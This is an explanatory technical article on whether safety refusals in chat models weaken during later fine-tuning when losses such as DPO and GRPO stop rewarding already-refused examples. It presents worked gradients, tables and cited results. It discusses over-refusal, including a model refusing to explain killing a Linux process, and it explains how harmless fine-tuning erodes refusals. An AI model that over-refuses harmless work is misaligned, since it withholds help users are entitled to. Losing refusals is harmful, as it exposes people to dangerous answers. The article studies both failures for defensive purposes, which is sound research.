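# Do safety behaviours lose protection when training stops rewarding examples the model already gets right?

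## What satisfied examples, margins and forgetting mean

Companies that release AI chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. More training often follows this safety training, either at the company or at a customer that adapts the model to its own work. Many training methods change the model mainly in response to examples it still gets wrong, and little or not at all in response to examples it gets right. If a model learns its refusals early and well, they will be among the first behaviours that training stops reinforcing. It is not obvious whether this makes them easier to lose.

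Suppose a model refuses the nerve-agent request every time its developer tries it. The request then counts as solved by the measure that drives training, and it contributes almost nothing to later changes in the model. The developer finishes training on other material and releases the model. A customer then trains it on a few thousand harmless programming exercises, none of which mentions weapons. Afterwards, the model may answer the request it used to refuse.

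Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how much safety behaviour models lose during later training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that complied with 5.8% of a set of 240 harmful requests, and trained it in turn on code generation, German-language summaries and science questions. Averaged over the six possible orders of those tasks, the model then complied with 33.5% of the harmful requests. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, went from 52.1% to 68.7%. They used both models as released and did not vary the original safety training, so their figures show that refusals erode but not whether a weaker training signal on examples the model already got right contributed to the erosion.

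### How training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. A loss measures how far the model is from the desired output on an example. If the model gives the desired token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. Each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so every example in the batch influences how the same set of weights changes.

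Even with this simple loss, the gradient shrinks as the model improves. The loss's slope with respect to the model's raw score for the desired token is p − 1, so its magnitude falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A satisfied example is one on which the model already meets the objective, and attenuation is the shrinking of the example's gradient as the model approaches that point.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on web text into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers token by token. Preference training compares two complete answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rewards them, and the update makes the better-rewarded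 ones more likely. Common versions compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If every sampled answer to a harmful request is a refusal with the same reward, none scores above the average and the gradient from that prompt is zero.

Developers combine these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, trains a model on about a million supervised examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on roughly ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek's R1 recipe returns to supervised fine-tuning after a long stretch of reinforcement learning, then adds more reinforcement learning. Developers, as well as their customers, therefore routinely fine-tune models that have already been through earlier stages of training.

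### Refusals and how researchers score them

A model trained only on web text does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining. Some now train for a wider range of safe behaviour. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that are as helpful as safety allows, rather than training it either to comply or to refuse.

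Refusal appears to be separate from what the model knows. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that Du and colleagues found that post-training changes this direction while preserving the model's representations of knowledge. Other researchers dispute that a single direction fully explains refusal. But if refusal is separate from knowledge, a model that refuses still has the information it withholds, and losing the refusal alone would be enough to make it dangerous.

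The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Lambert describes a well-known case of over-refusal from 2023 in which a chat model would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses the two failures together. Good models now do well on both. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of recent models.

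The second rate also helps to explain what the Llama model lost. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested it on harmless prompts that look alarming, it refused 72.4% of them before the extra training and 12.3% afterwards. Training on harmless tasks seems to have made it less likely to refuse anything suspicious, whether harmful or not. The refusal rate depends heavily on the test, since the same model refused only 4.8% of another set of harmless prompts before the extra training.

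### The preference margin

For a harmful request, a preference pair might consist of a refusal and a list of instructions. The preference margin is the model's log-probability for the refusal minus its log-probability for the instructions. If these are −8 and −14, the margin is 6, and the model is about 400 times as likely to write that refusal as those instructions (e⁶ ≈ 403).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), now a widely used method, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO measures the margin relative to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. If the reference gives the same two responses −12 and −13, its margin is 1 and the relative margin is 5. Every pair starts at a relative margin of zero. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that the pair's gradient has a weight of one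 half at that point. At a relative margin of 5, the weight is about 0.007 if the method's scaling constant is 1.

A pair can be satisfied without being safe. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the reference has a margin of −3 and the model in training has reached −1. The model still favours the rejected response, but the relative margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.119. They call this premature satisfaction.

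A margin also doesn't measure how probable the refusal is. If the log-probability of the refusal fell from −8 to −20 and that of the other response in the pair fell from −14 to −40, the margin would grow from 6 to 20. The refusal would still become far rarer, and the lost probability would go to responses outside the pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) documents this kind of collapse and concludes that the margin alone is not enough to measure healthy training.

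### Forgetting and rehearsal

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a learned behaviour through training on something else. It happens because all behaviours share the same weights. A training step that improves code generation also changes weights that refusals depend on, and the coding data has no examples that would show the damage. The term is older than chat models and usually refers to lost skills, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies it to safety, citing the finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

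Researchers often measure how much a model has changed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If only two responses are possible, and the original model refuses 99% of the time and the later one 90%, the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.07. Taking the two models in the opposite order gives about 0.14, so papers have to specify the direction.

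Rehearsal, or replay, mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 in each task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. A trainer can either train the model on the written responses, as in supervised fine-tuning, or use logit distillation, which trains it to reproduce the raw scores that the original model gave each token so that it keeps the original's behaviour, including its faults. A model can also generate substitutes for stored examples, an approach that *GR-SAP* (2026) applies to safety. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* found that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries.

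### Three situations that are easy to confuse

A refusal can lack a training signal at three points in a model's development, and evidence about one point does not necessarily apply to another.

(a) The signal fades during the safety training itself. All the safety examples are still in the data, but satisfied ones produce only small gradients while harder examples keep changing the shared weights. If the refusal starts to weaken, its loss rises and its gradient, called the corrective gradient, grows again. In this case, fading changes the margin by which the refusal clears the threshold, and perhaps which features of a request trigger it.

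(b) Safety examples remain in a later mixture but carry little gradient. The pair with a relative margin of 5 has a weight of about 0.007. If training on coding data reduces that margin to zero, the weight rises to 0.5, roughly 75 times as much. The safety examples therefore protect the behaviour only after it has slipped somewhat, and the amount of slippage depends on how strongly the other data reduce the margin. They also protect only the requests in the mixture and similar ones. If a refusal erodes on a quite different request, the loss does not rise.

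(c) Safety examples are absent from later training. The gradient is an average over the examples in the data, so a missing example adds nothing to it under any objective. An absent refusal therefore gets zero gradient even from a loss that never fades on examples the model already gets right. The customer with the programming exercises is in this position, as was the Llama model when its attack success rate rose to 33.5%.

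In situation (c), the earlier objective can matter only through the state in which it left the model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that the first stage has to produce a model whose good behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning, because protective measures during later training work only if whoever does that training uses them. That state could include the size of the margins, the cues that trigger a refusal, and how steeply refusal falls off as the weights change. An attack success rate measured before the later training can miss all of these. For example, two models with margins of 6 and 20 may both refuse practically every test request.

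### Two rival expectations

One view is that refusals end up shallow or unguarded when the training signal fades, because training stops at the first solution that satisfies the objective. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes how this could happen. Words such as "exploit" appear so often beside refusals in safety data that a model can succeed by reacting to the word. The gradient then vanishes before the model has learned to judge what the user intends. Premature satisfaction, where the signal weakens while the model is still wrong, is consistent with this view. The vanishing-gradient explanation is plausible, but it is based on a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, and is not yet a measurement of what refusals in a large model depend on.

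*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this view less than it seems to. It derives that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, which begin a refusal, and hardly affects the rest. This shallowness arises because the gradients at later positions are already small in the base model, before it has learned to refuse anything, so keeping the training signal on satisfied examples would not by itself correct it.

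The opposing view is that fading spares the model unnecessary drift, and that the signal returns when it is needed. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the fading weight from their method could make the language model degenerate. Research on forgetting gives another reason to avoid unnecessary drift. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52.

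Those benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning and coding, not refusals. In a more relevant study, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models of several sizes for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety scores fell as the divergence grew, though larger models lost less. But both groups measured how much models changed during the later training, whereas attenuation limits how much they change during the safety training. A model that changed little while learning to refuse may still change a great deal afterwards. The training signal can also return only in situations (a) and (b), where there is an example to supply it.

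For situation (c), a controlled comparison could decide between the two views. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same safety data, one with a loss that fades on satisfied examples and one with a loss that does not. They would stop both at the same attack success and over-refusal rates, then fine-tune both on the same harmless data. If one copy then complied with more harmful requests at a similar over-refusal rate, the difference would come from the loss used in safety training.

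## Preference losses that fade once the right answer is preferred

Preference losses differ mainly in how they treat a pair that the model already ranks correctly. In DPO, the gradient from such a pair shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows. Other losses cut the gradient to zero once the margin reaches a fixed size, or reverse it so that training narrows a margin that has grown too wide. The choice of loss affects how wide the margin gets for a refusal that the model learned early, and how far that margin can shrink before training restores it.

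### The DPO gradient

DPO compares the model's preference margin on a pair, m, with the reference model's margin, m₀. It uses the scaled relative margin z = β(m − m₀), where β is a positive constant the developer chooses. Rafailov and colleagues interpret z as the difference in reward between the two responses. They then apply the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which a person picks the preferred response with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid function σ is 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows. The loss on the pair is −log σ(z).

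The slope of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). Training changes m but not m₀, so the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−z) · (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)),

where π is the probability that the model gives a response and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A training step moves against this gradient and so widens the margin. The factor σ(−z) is the pair's weight, and it sets how much the pair counts. At the start of training m equals m₀ and the weight is 0.5. For large z the weight is close to e^(−z), so each further unit of z cuts it by a little under two-thirds, but it never reaches zero.

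Under DPO a margin can therefore grow indefinitely, though very slowly. If one pair determined every step and the rest of its gradient stayed the same size, z would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching z = 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching z = 5.

How soon the fading starts depends heavily on β. The weight of 0.007 at a relative margin of 5 is for β = 1. Yuan and colleagues chose between β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 for their DPO runs, which gives a weight of 0.38 or 0.49 at the same margin. Reaching z = 5 would then take a relative margin of 50 or 500. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so pairs of long responses can produce large margins. Short refusals in a lightly trained model may keep much more of their gradient than they would at β = 1.

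Yuan and colleagues also went through the training data only once, so a pair's weight depended on what the model had already learned from similar pairs. If a refusal weakens later in such a run, the corrective gradient has to come from similar pairs, because the original pair does not appear again.

### Losses that stop or reverse

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation models with a hinge loss, max(0, δ − m), where m is the margin and δ is a threshold. A pair has a weight of 1 while m is below δ, however close, and a weight of exactly zero once m reaches δ. If m later falls below δ, the full weight returns at once.

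This loss has no reference model, so it depends on whether the model itself prefers the right response. But the threshold can be low. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, which on a safety pair would end the hinge term's training signal once the refusal was 2.7 times as likely as the harmful response. Their full loss also has a second term, −λ log π(target), which trains the model to imitate a chosen response and does not switch off at the threshold. If the targets were refusals, they would still get some signal after the hinge term reached zero, but this is the ordinary supervised signal, which also fades as the target becomes probable.

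Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, measured how many pairs get zero gradient under a hinge loss. They trained open chat models on general preference data, and defined the margin as the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses. The share of pairs with zero gradient rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400, and the model did best on chat benchmarks while learning from only about half of its data. Raising the cutoff improved the results at first and then made them worse. They also proved that a logistic loss like DPO's, applied to the same margin, approaches the hinge loss as β goes to infinity, so a large β makes the gradient fade more abruptly.

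The squared loss was proposed to keep margins from growing without limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair of responses on which every annotator agrees. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this agreement only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's optimal solution then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever value of β the developer chose to keep the model near its reference. This is common in small datasets, because a pair with a single label looks unanimous even if one person in five would have disagreed. Refusal data are probably an extreme case, since hardly any annotator would prefer instructions for making a nerve agent to a refusal.

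Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss (m − m₀ − 1/(2τ))², where τ is a constant. Its slope with respect to m is 2(m − m₀ − 1/(2τ)), which is zero when the relative margin equals 1/(2τ) and positive above it. Once a refusal exceeds this target, training therefore makes it less likely relative to the harmful response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target is also the same for every pair. A refusal paired with weapon instructions is trained towards the same relative margin as a summary paired with a nearly equivalent one.

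Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write all three losses as functions of z, scaled so that the hinge threshold and the squared loss's target are both at z = 1. The table gives the weight each loss puts on the direction that widens the margin, where a negative weight narrows the margin.

| z | DPO: σ(−z) | Hinge | Squared: 2(1 − z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 6 |
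| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 |

Values are best compared within a column, not across columns, because the learning rate can rescale a whole column. Tang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that the smooth losses behave similarly near z = 0. The large differences are at high z, where the satisfied pairs are.

Those differences had little effect on summary quality. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six loss shapes and a range of values of β, and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six reached similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. A developer can apparently choose a loss whose push stops or reverses once the model prefers the right answer, without making summaries much worse. But an average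 score on summaries would not show whether a rarely needed behaviour such as refusal had become easier to undo.

### Premature satisfaction

Premature satisfaction occurs because DPO's weight depends on how far the model has moved from its reference, regardless of whether the model now prefers the right response. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the reference has a margin of −3, the model has a margin of −1 and β = 1, so the weight is already down to 0.119. If this were a safety pair, the model would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the harmful instructions as the refusal. The gradient has not vanished, so enough further training would correct the ranking, but until then pairs with larger weights have more influence on each step.

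DPO can also give a large weight to a pair the model already ranks correctly. Suppose the reference has a margin of 6 in favour of a refusal and the model's margin has fallen to 5. Then z is −1 and the weight is 0.731, about six times that of the pair the model gets wrong, although the model is still nearly 150 times as likely to refuse as to write those instructions. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) treats both cases as faults, calling the weak signal on the misranked pair underfitting and the strong signal on the correctly ranked pair overfitting. The second label seems wrong if the aim is to preserve refusals, because the strong signal corrects the model well before the refusal is in danger. A logistic loss with no reference model would give the same pair a weight of only 0.007. This benefit depends on a reference that already refuses, as it would if a developer ran a further round of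 DPO on a model that had already been through safety training.

Yuan and colleagues correct the first problem and leave the second case alone. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces m₀ with max{0, m₀}:

loss = −log σ(β(m − max{0, m₀})).

The method treats the reference as neutral, with a margin of 0, when the reference prefers the wrong response, and otherwise changes nothing. The pair with a reference margin of −3 and a model margin of −1 then has z = −1 and a weight of 0.731, and the weight does not fall to 0.119 until the model's margin reaches 2.

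To see how many pairs this affects, they computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 comparisons between chat responses. Better-trained references preferred the rejected response less often, but even the strongest of the three they tried had a negative margin on about 45% of pairs. Premature satisfaction can occur on any of these pairs but won't occur on all of them, since some will cross zero during training. Many evidently do not cross. In a run with matched settings, the model trained with DPO gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 55.9% of evaluation pairs, compared with 60.4% for the model trained with HyPO.

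On chat benchmarks, the complete method beat DPO by an average relative margin of 41.2%. Clipping accounts for only part of that gain, because the complete method also uses a stronger reference and adds a constant to the margin that each pair must reach, which delays the fading for every pair. In tests on two Llama models, the complete method led DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points.

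The number of refusal pairs in the affected region is hard to estimate because UltraFeedback consists of general chat and Yuan and colleagues did not test refusals. Response length may lower the number. Every extra token reduces a response's total log-probability, so a one-sentence refusal can easily be more probable than one particular page of instructions, even if the model usually complies by writing some other page. The reference margin would then be positive and HyPO would change nothing. For the same reason, a positive margin on such a pair is weak evidence that the model refuses.

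The correction also has a drawback when the labels are wrong, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an annotator preferred a refusal to a helpful answer about killing a Linux process. A sensible reference model would favour the answer, and DPO's training signal would fade once the model had moved some way towards refusing. HyPO would keep training the model towards refusal until the refusal was the more probable response, which could add to over-refusal.

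A satisfied pair can even leave the harmful response more probable than it was before training. A separate group, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived what one small DPO step does to each response. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, the rejected log-probability changes by approximately

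C · (g₁·g₂ − |g₂|²),

where C is the step size times β times σ(−z). The product g₁·g₂ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it exceeds |g₂|², the step makes the rejected response more likely, and the margin widens only because the preferred response gains more. When the group trained Mistral 7B on preferences between summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise, whereas with Llama-3 8B both tended to fall. As z grows, C shrinks, so the pair itself does little to bring a raised harmful response back down. The group found that the gradients align most when the two responses share many tokens. A flat refusal and a set of instructions share few, so the risk is probably greater for pairs in which both responses discuss the harmful topic and only one gives away too much.

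### Fading faster, and favouring correct pairs

Two modifications of DPO multiply its loss by opposite kinds of factor. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, designed theirs for models that learn a series of preference tasks in turn, and use it together with rehearsal of stored pairs. They argue that DPO "treats every sample with equal force" and so keeps disturbing the model on pairs it has mastered. As a description of DPO this is inaccurate, since its weight already shrinks as the margin grows. What their focalized loss does is to make the weight fall faster:

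loss = −(1 − σ(r))² · log σ(r),

where r is the same quantity as z. To find the gradient, write p for σ(r) and q for 1 − p. The slope of p with respect to r is pq. The product rule then gives a weight of

q³ − 2pq² log p.

The first term is DPO's weight, q, multiplied by the factor q². The second term arises because that factor changes as the margin grows, and it is positive because log p is negative. At r = 2, q is 0.119 and p is 0.881, so the focalized weight is 0.0017 + 0.0032, or about 0.005. DPO's weight there is 0.119, about 24 times as large. For large r, the focalized weight is close to 3e^(−3r), so it falls by a factor of about 20 with each unit of r, while DPO's falls by a factor of 2.7.

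Li and colleagues write that the factor (1 − σ(r))² "remains close to 1" when r is zero or below, so that the loss there is nearly identical to DPO's. This holds only for badly misranked pairs. The factor is 0.25 at r = 0 and does not reach 0.9 until r falls to about −2.9. The second term makes the gradient shrink less than the loss, but at r = 0 the gradient weight is still 0.298, against DPO's 0.5. New pairs start at r = 0, so the focalized loss begins with about 60% of DPO's gradient on the examples the model is supposed to learn at full strength. On badly misranked pairs, its gradient slightly exceeds DPO's.

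For a rehearsed refusal the difference is much larger. At r = 5 the focalized weight is about 0.0000009, so the pair has practically no effect even though it is still in the data. r would have to fall to about 1.9 before the focalized loss gave the pair the weight that DPO gives it at r = 5. Whether it falls that far depends on how strongly the rest of the training data pushes it down.

FocalPO goes in the other direction. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from a finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks, even though it gives them the largest weights. They conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank. Their loss is

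loss = −σ(z)^γ · log σ(z),

with γ set to 0.05. With p and q defined as before, the same derivation gives a weight of p^γ · q · (1 + γ log p).

| Scaled margin | DPO | Focalized loss | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1.05 | 0.580 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.08 | 0.708 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0000009 | 0.0067 |

FocalPO favours correctly ranked pairs only in relative terms, by reducing the weight of misranked pairs while leaving the weight of satisfied ones almost the same as in DPO. Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for margins close to zero, but with γ at 0.05 the weight given by their formula peaks at about z = −2.2, where the model ranks pairs wrongly. They first tried multiplying the loss by (1 − σ(z))^(−γ), which would have raised the weight of satisfied pairs slightly, to about 0.008 at z = 5. That version often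 produced undefined gradients in training, so they replaced it with an approximation.

They tested FocalPO on two chat benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 54.7% of comparisons after FocalPO and 48.2% after DPO, while a Mistral 7B model won 22.5% and 20.6%. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, where Llama won 34.6% after FocalPO and 33.1% after DPO, and Mistral won 17.1% and 16.4%. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own setup, FocalPO again beat DPO on AlpacaEval with both models, but the Llama model did slightly worse with it on Arena-Hard, at 30.2% against 31.5% with DPO. In the original experiments, the Llama model also scored lower on school mathematics problems after FocalPO, at 72.6% against 75.4%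 after DPO.

Liu and colleagues also tried a factor of (1 − σ(z)), a milder form of the one in LifeAlign, and found that it did worse than DPO. This is some evidence against fading the weight faster, at least for chat quality. The comparison is uneven, however, because at z = 2 that factor cuts the weight from 0.119 to 0.028, while FocalPO barely changes it. The result also doesn't show whether the harm came from giving correct pairs too little weight or from giving misranked pairs, some of which may have had wrong labels, too much. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, report better ranking accuracy and benchmark results from a method that suppresses the gradient on correct pairs and amplifies it on misranked ones. They built it on a different base loss, with length-normalised margins and no reference model, so the two results can both be right.

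None of these comparisons involved refusals. Liu and colleagues did not measure attack success or over-refusal, or fine-tune their models further on other data, and they list safety evaluation as future work. In safety data with reliable labels, the misranked pairs are the harmful requests that the model would still answer. FocalPO would reduce the training signal on those pairs, by about 40% at z = −5.

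A controlled test of whether fading makes refusals easier to lose needs a comparison loss that does not fade. FocalPO would not work, because its weight at z = 5 is as small as DPO's. Simply removing DPO's weight is risky, since Rafailov and colleagues saw degenerate text when they did so. A hinge loss with a high threshold looks more practical, because every pair would keep a weight of 1 until its margin reached the threshold. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that too high a threshold would lower the quality of the model's other answers, so the experimenter would have to match the two models on general ability as well as on refusals.

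## Reinforcement learning on prompts the model already handles

DPO trains on preference pairs that are fixed before training starts, and it gives a refusal the model already gets right a small weight each time it comes up. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, and the training signal depends on how their rewards differ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, therefore gives such a refusal no reward signal most of the time, and a large one on the rare occasion when a sampled response goes wrong.

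### How GRPO scores a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training on mathematics. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, commonly 8 or 16.
2. A checking rule or a reward model gives each response a reward, r.
3. Each response gets an advantage, A = (r − mean)/sd, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
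4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move any token's probability.
5. The loss also includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the model and a frozen reference model.

Older methods used a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the mean reward of the group of responses instead. A response's advantage then depends entirely on the other responses to the same prompt. Lambert explains that this is why developers often sample far more responses per prompt.

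*AlphaAlign* (2025) uses a yes-or-no reward for safety training. A rule checks whether the final answer is a refusal and whether that matches the request's harmful or harmless label. If all eight responses to a harmful request are refusals, every reward equals the mean, so this zero-variance group adds nothing to GRPO's reward gradient. The same happens if all eight responses comply, so GRPO cannot correct a model that always answers a particular harmful request.

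If seven responses refuse and one complies, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each refusal gets an advantage of 0.38 and the harmful response gets −2.65. The absolute values of these advantages add up to 5.3. In an evenly split group, every advantage would be 1 or −1, and the total would be 8, the largest possible. A single failure therefore restores about two-thirds of the maximum signal.

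A graded reward behaves differently because eight refusals would rarely get identical scores. If their scores ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation would scale those small differences up to advantages of ordinary size. The model would learn which wording of a refusal scores best, but it would not learn to refuse rather than comply, because every response in the group is a refusal.

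### How often a slipping refusal shows up

If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its responses, a group of K responses has zero variance with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*). The table applies this formula to a refusal that has started to fail.

| Share of responses that fail | Chance that a group of 8 contains a failure | Group of 16 | Average visits until a failure appears, groups of 8 |
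|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 125 |

If a model fails on a given prompt 1% of the time, a training run that goes through its data once or twice will probably not sample a failure. But a user who sends the same prompt 69 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The calculation treats each prompt separately, which overstates the problem when many refusals weaken together. If 1,000 harmful requests each came to have a 1% failure rate, about 77 groups in one pass would contain a failure. Because the model uses the same weights for all the requests, correcting those 77 would probably help the rest. A weakened refusal is more likely to go uncorrected when it affects one unusual kind of request, with few similar requests in the data.

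A small group of responses is also poor evidence that the model reliably handles a prompt. If it refuses eight times out of eight, its failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, using maths questions that a small model almost never solved. With 8 to 16 responses per question, two rounds of labelling produced sets of hard questions that overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimated that 90% overlap would take about 242 responses per question. Of 218 questions that had earned no reward in at least one training run, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

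### Keeping, discarding, removing and recycling

Prompts the model already handles become more common as training goes on. *sGPO* (2026) found that the share of problems with a success rate of at least 75% grew from 9.1% to 34.4% after one pass of a maths run. Sampling responses takes a lot of computation, so developers have good reason to stop doing it for these problems.

When the model already handles a prompt, plain GRPO keeps it in the batch, where it contributes zero to the average reward gradient. The prompt comes up again on the next pass through the data, and if a response then fails, the corrective gradient returns. In the meantime, the zeros do little to protect the refusal. They shrink the average gradient, but the widely used Adam optimizers rescale their steps, which cancels most of a steady reduction.

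*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Adding this dynamic sampling to the rest of the recipe raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. A prompt is discarded for only one step and can return on a later pass, as it can under plain GRPO. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this rule preserves no signal for prompts the model can already solve and biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty.

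Permanently removing prompts is much riskier. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with a loss that contrasts the best responses in a group with the others, and it deletes any prompt with a success rate above 80%. In a group of eight responses, seven successes are enough for deletion. If a developer used these settings for safety, a prompt that the model fails to refuse 10% of the time would have an 81% chance of deletion the first time it was sampled, and one that it fails to refuse 25% of the time would have a 37% chance. The method also trains only on prompts where at least half of the responses fail, so a prompt that the model refused five or six times out of eight would stay in the pool but provide no training signal.

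The settings make sense for mathematics, where Zhang and Stratos got an average of 63.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.8 for DAPO. A model that keeps practising hard algebra also practises easy algebra. It is less clear that practising refusals on ambiguous requests would keep a model refusing blatantly harmful ones.

Coelho and colleagues do nearly the opposite when training models to answer questions by searching the web. They return zero-variance prompts to the pool and remove those that have produced an update. A prompt that the model always refused correctly would therefore stay in the pool until a failure appeared in training and triggered a correction. The prompt would then be removed, so a second failure would go unnoticed.

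Some developers skip prompts without sampling any responses. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to predict success rates from the text of a prompt, and keeps only prompts with predicted rates between 20% and 80%. The predictor learns from responses generated during training, so it gets no direct evidence if the main model starts failing on a skipped prompt. That prompt would return to training only if failures on similar prompts changed its predicted rate.

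| Treatment of a satisfied refusal | When the reward signal can return |
|---|---|
| Keep in the batch (plain GRPO) | On any later pass, if a sampled response fails |
| Discard for one step (DAPO) | On any later pass, if a sampled response fails |
| Recycle (Coelho and colleagues) | On a later draw, but only for one update |
| Skip on a prediction | After the prediction changes |
| Remove permanently (ReNCE) | Never |

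Under a reward like AlphaAlign's, harmless requests that the model always answers also form zero-variance groups, which give no training signal, while harmful requests with mixed responses keep pushing the model towards refusal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that refusals learned on harmful prompts under GRPO can spill over to harmless ones. If this happens, the missing signal would lead to more over-refusal, and the attack success rate might not rise.

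### Whether solved prompts come unsolved

The evidence that models get worse on prompts they already handle comes from mathematics, visual reasoning and web search, not from safety. Much of it also mixes real deterioration with sampling noise.

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about images. They called a problem mastered when every sampled response was correct, and reviewed mastered problems later in the run. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. This could happen without any forgetting, because a problem with a constant success rate of 97% would produce a mixture in about 22% of groups of eight responses.

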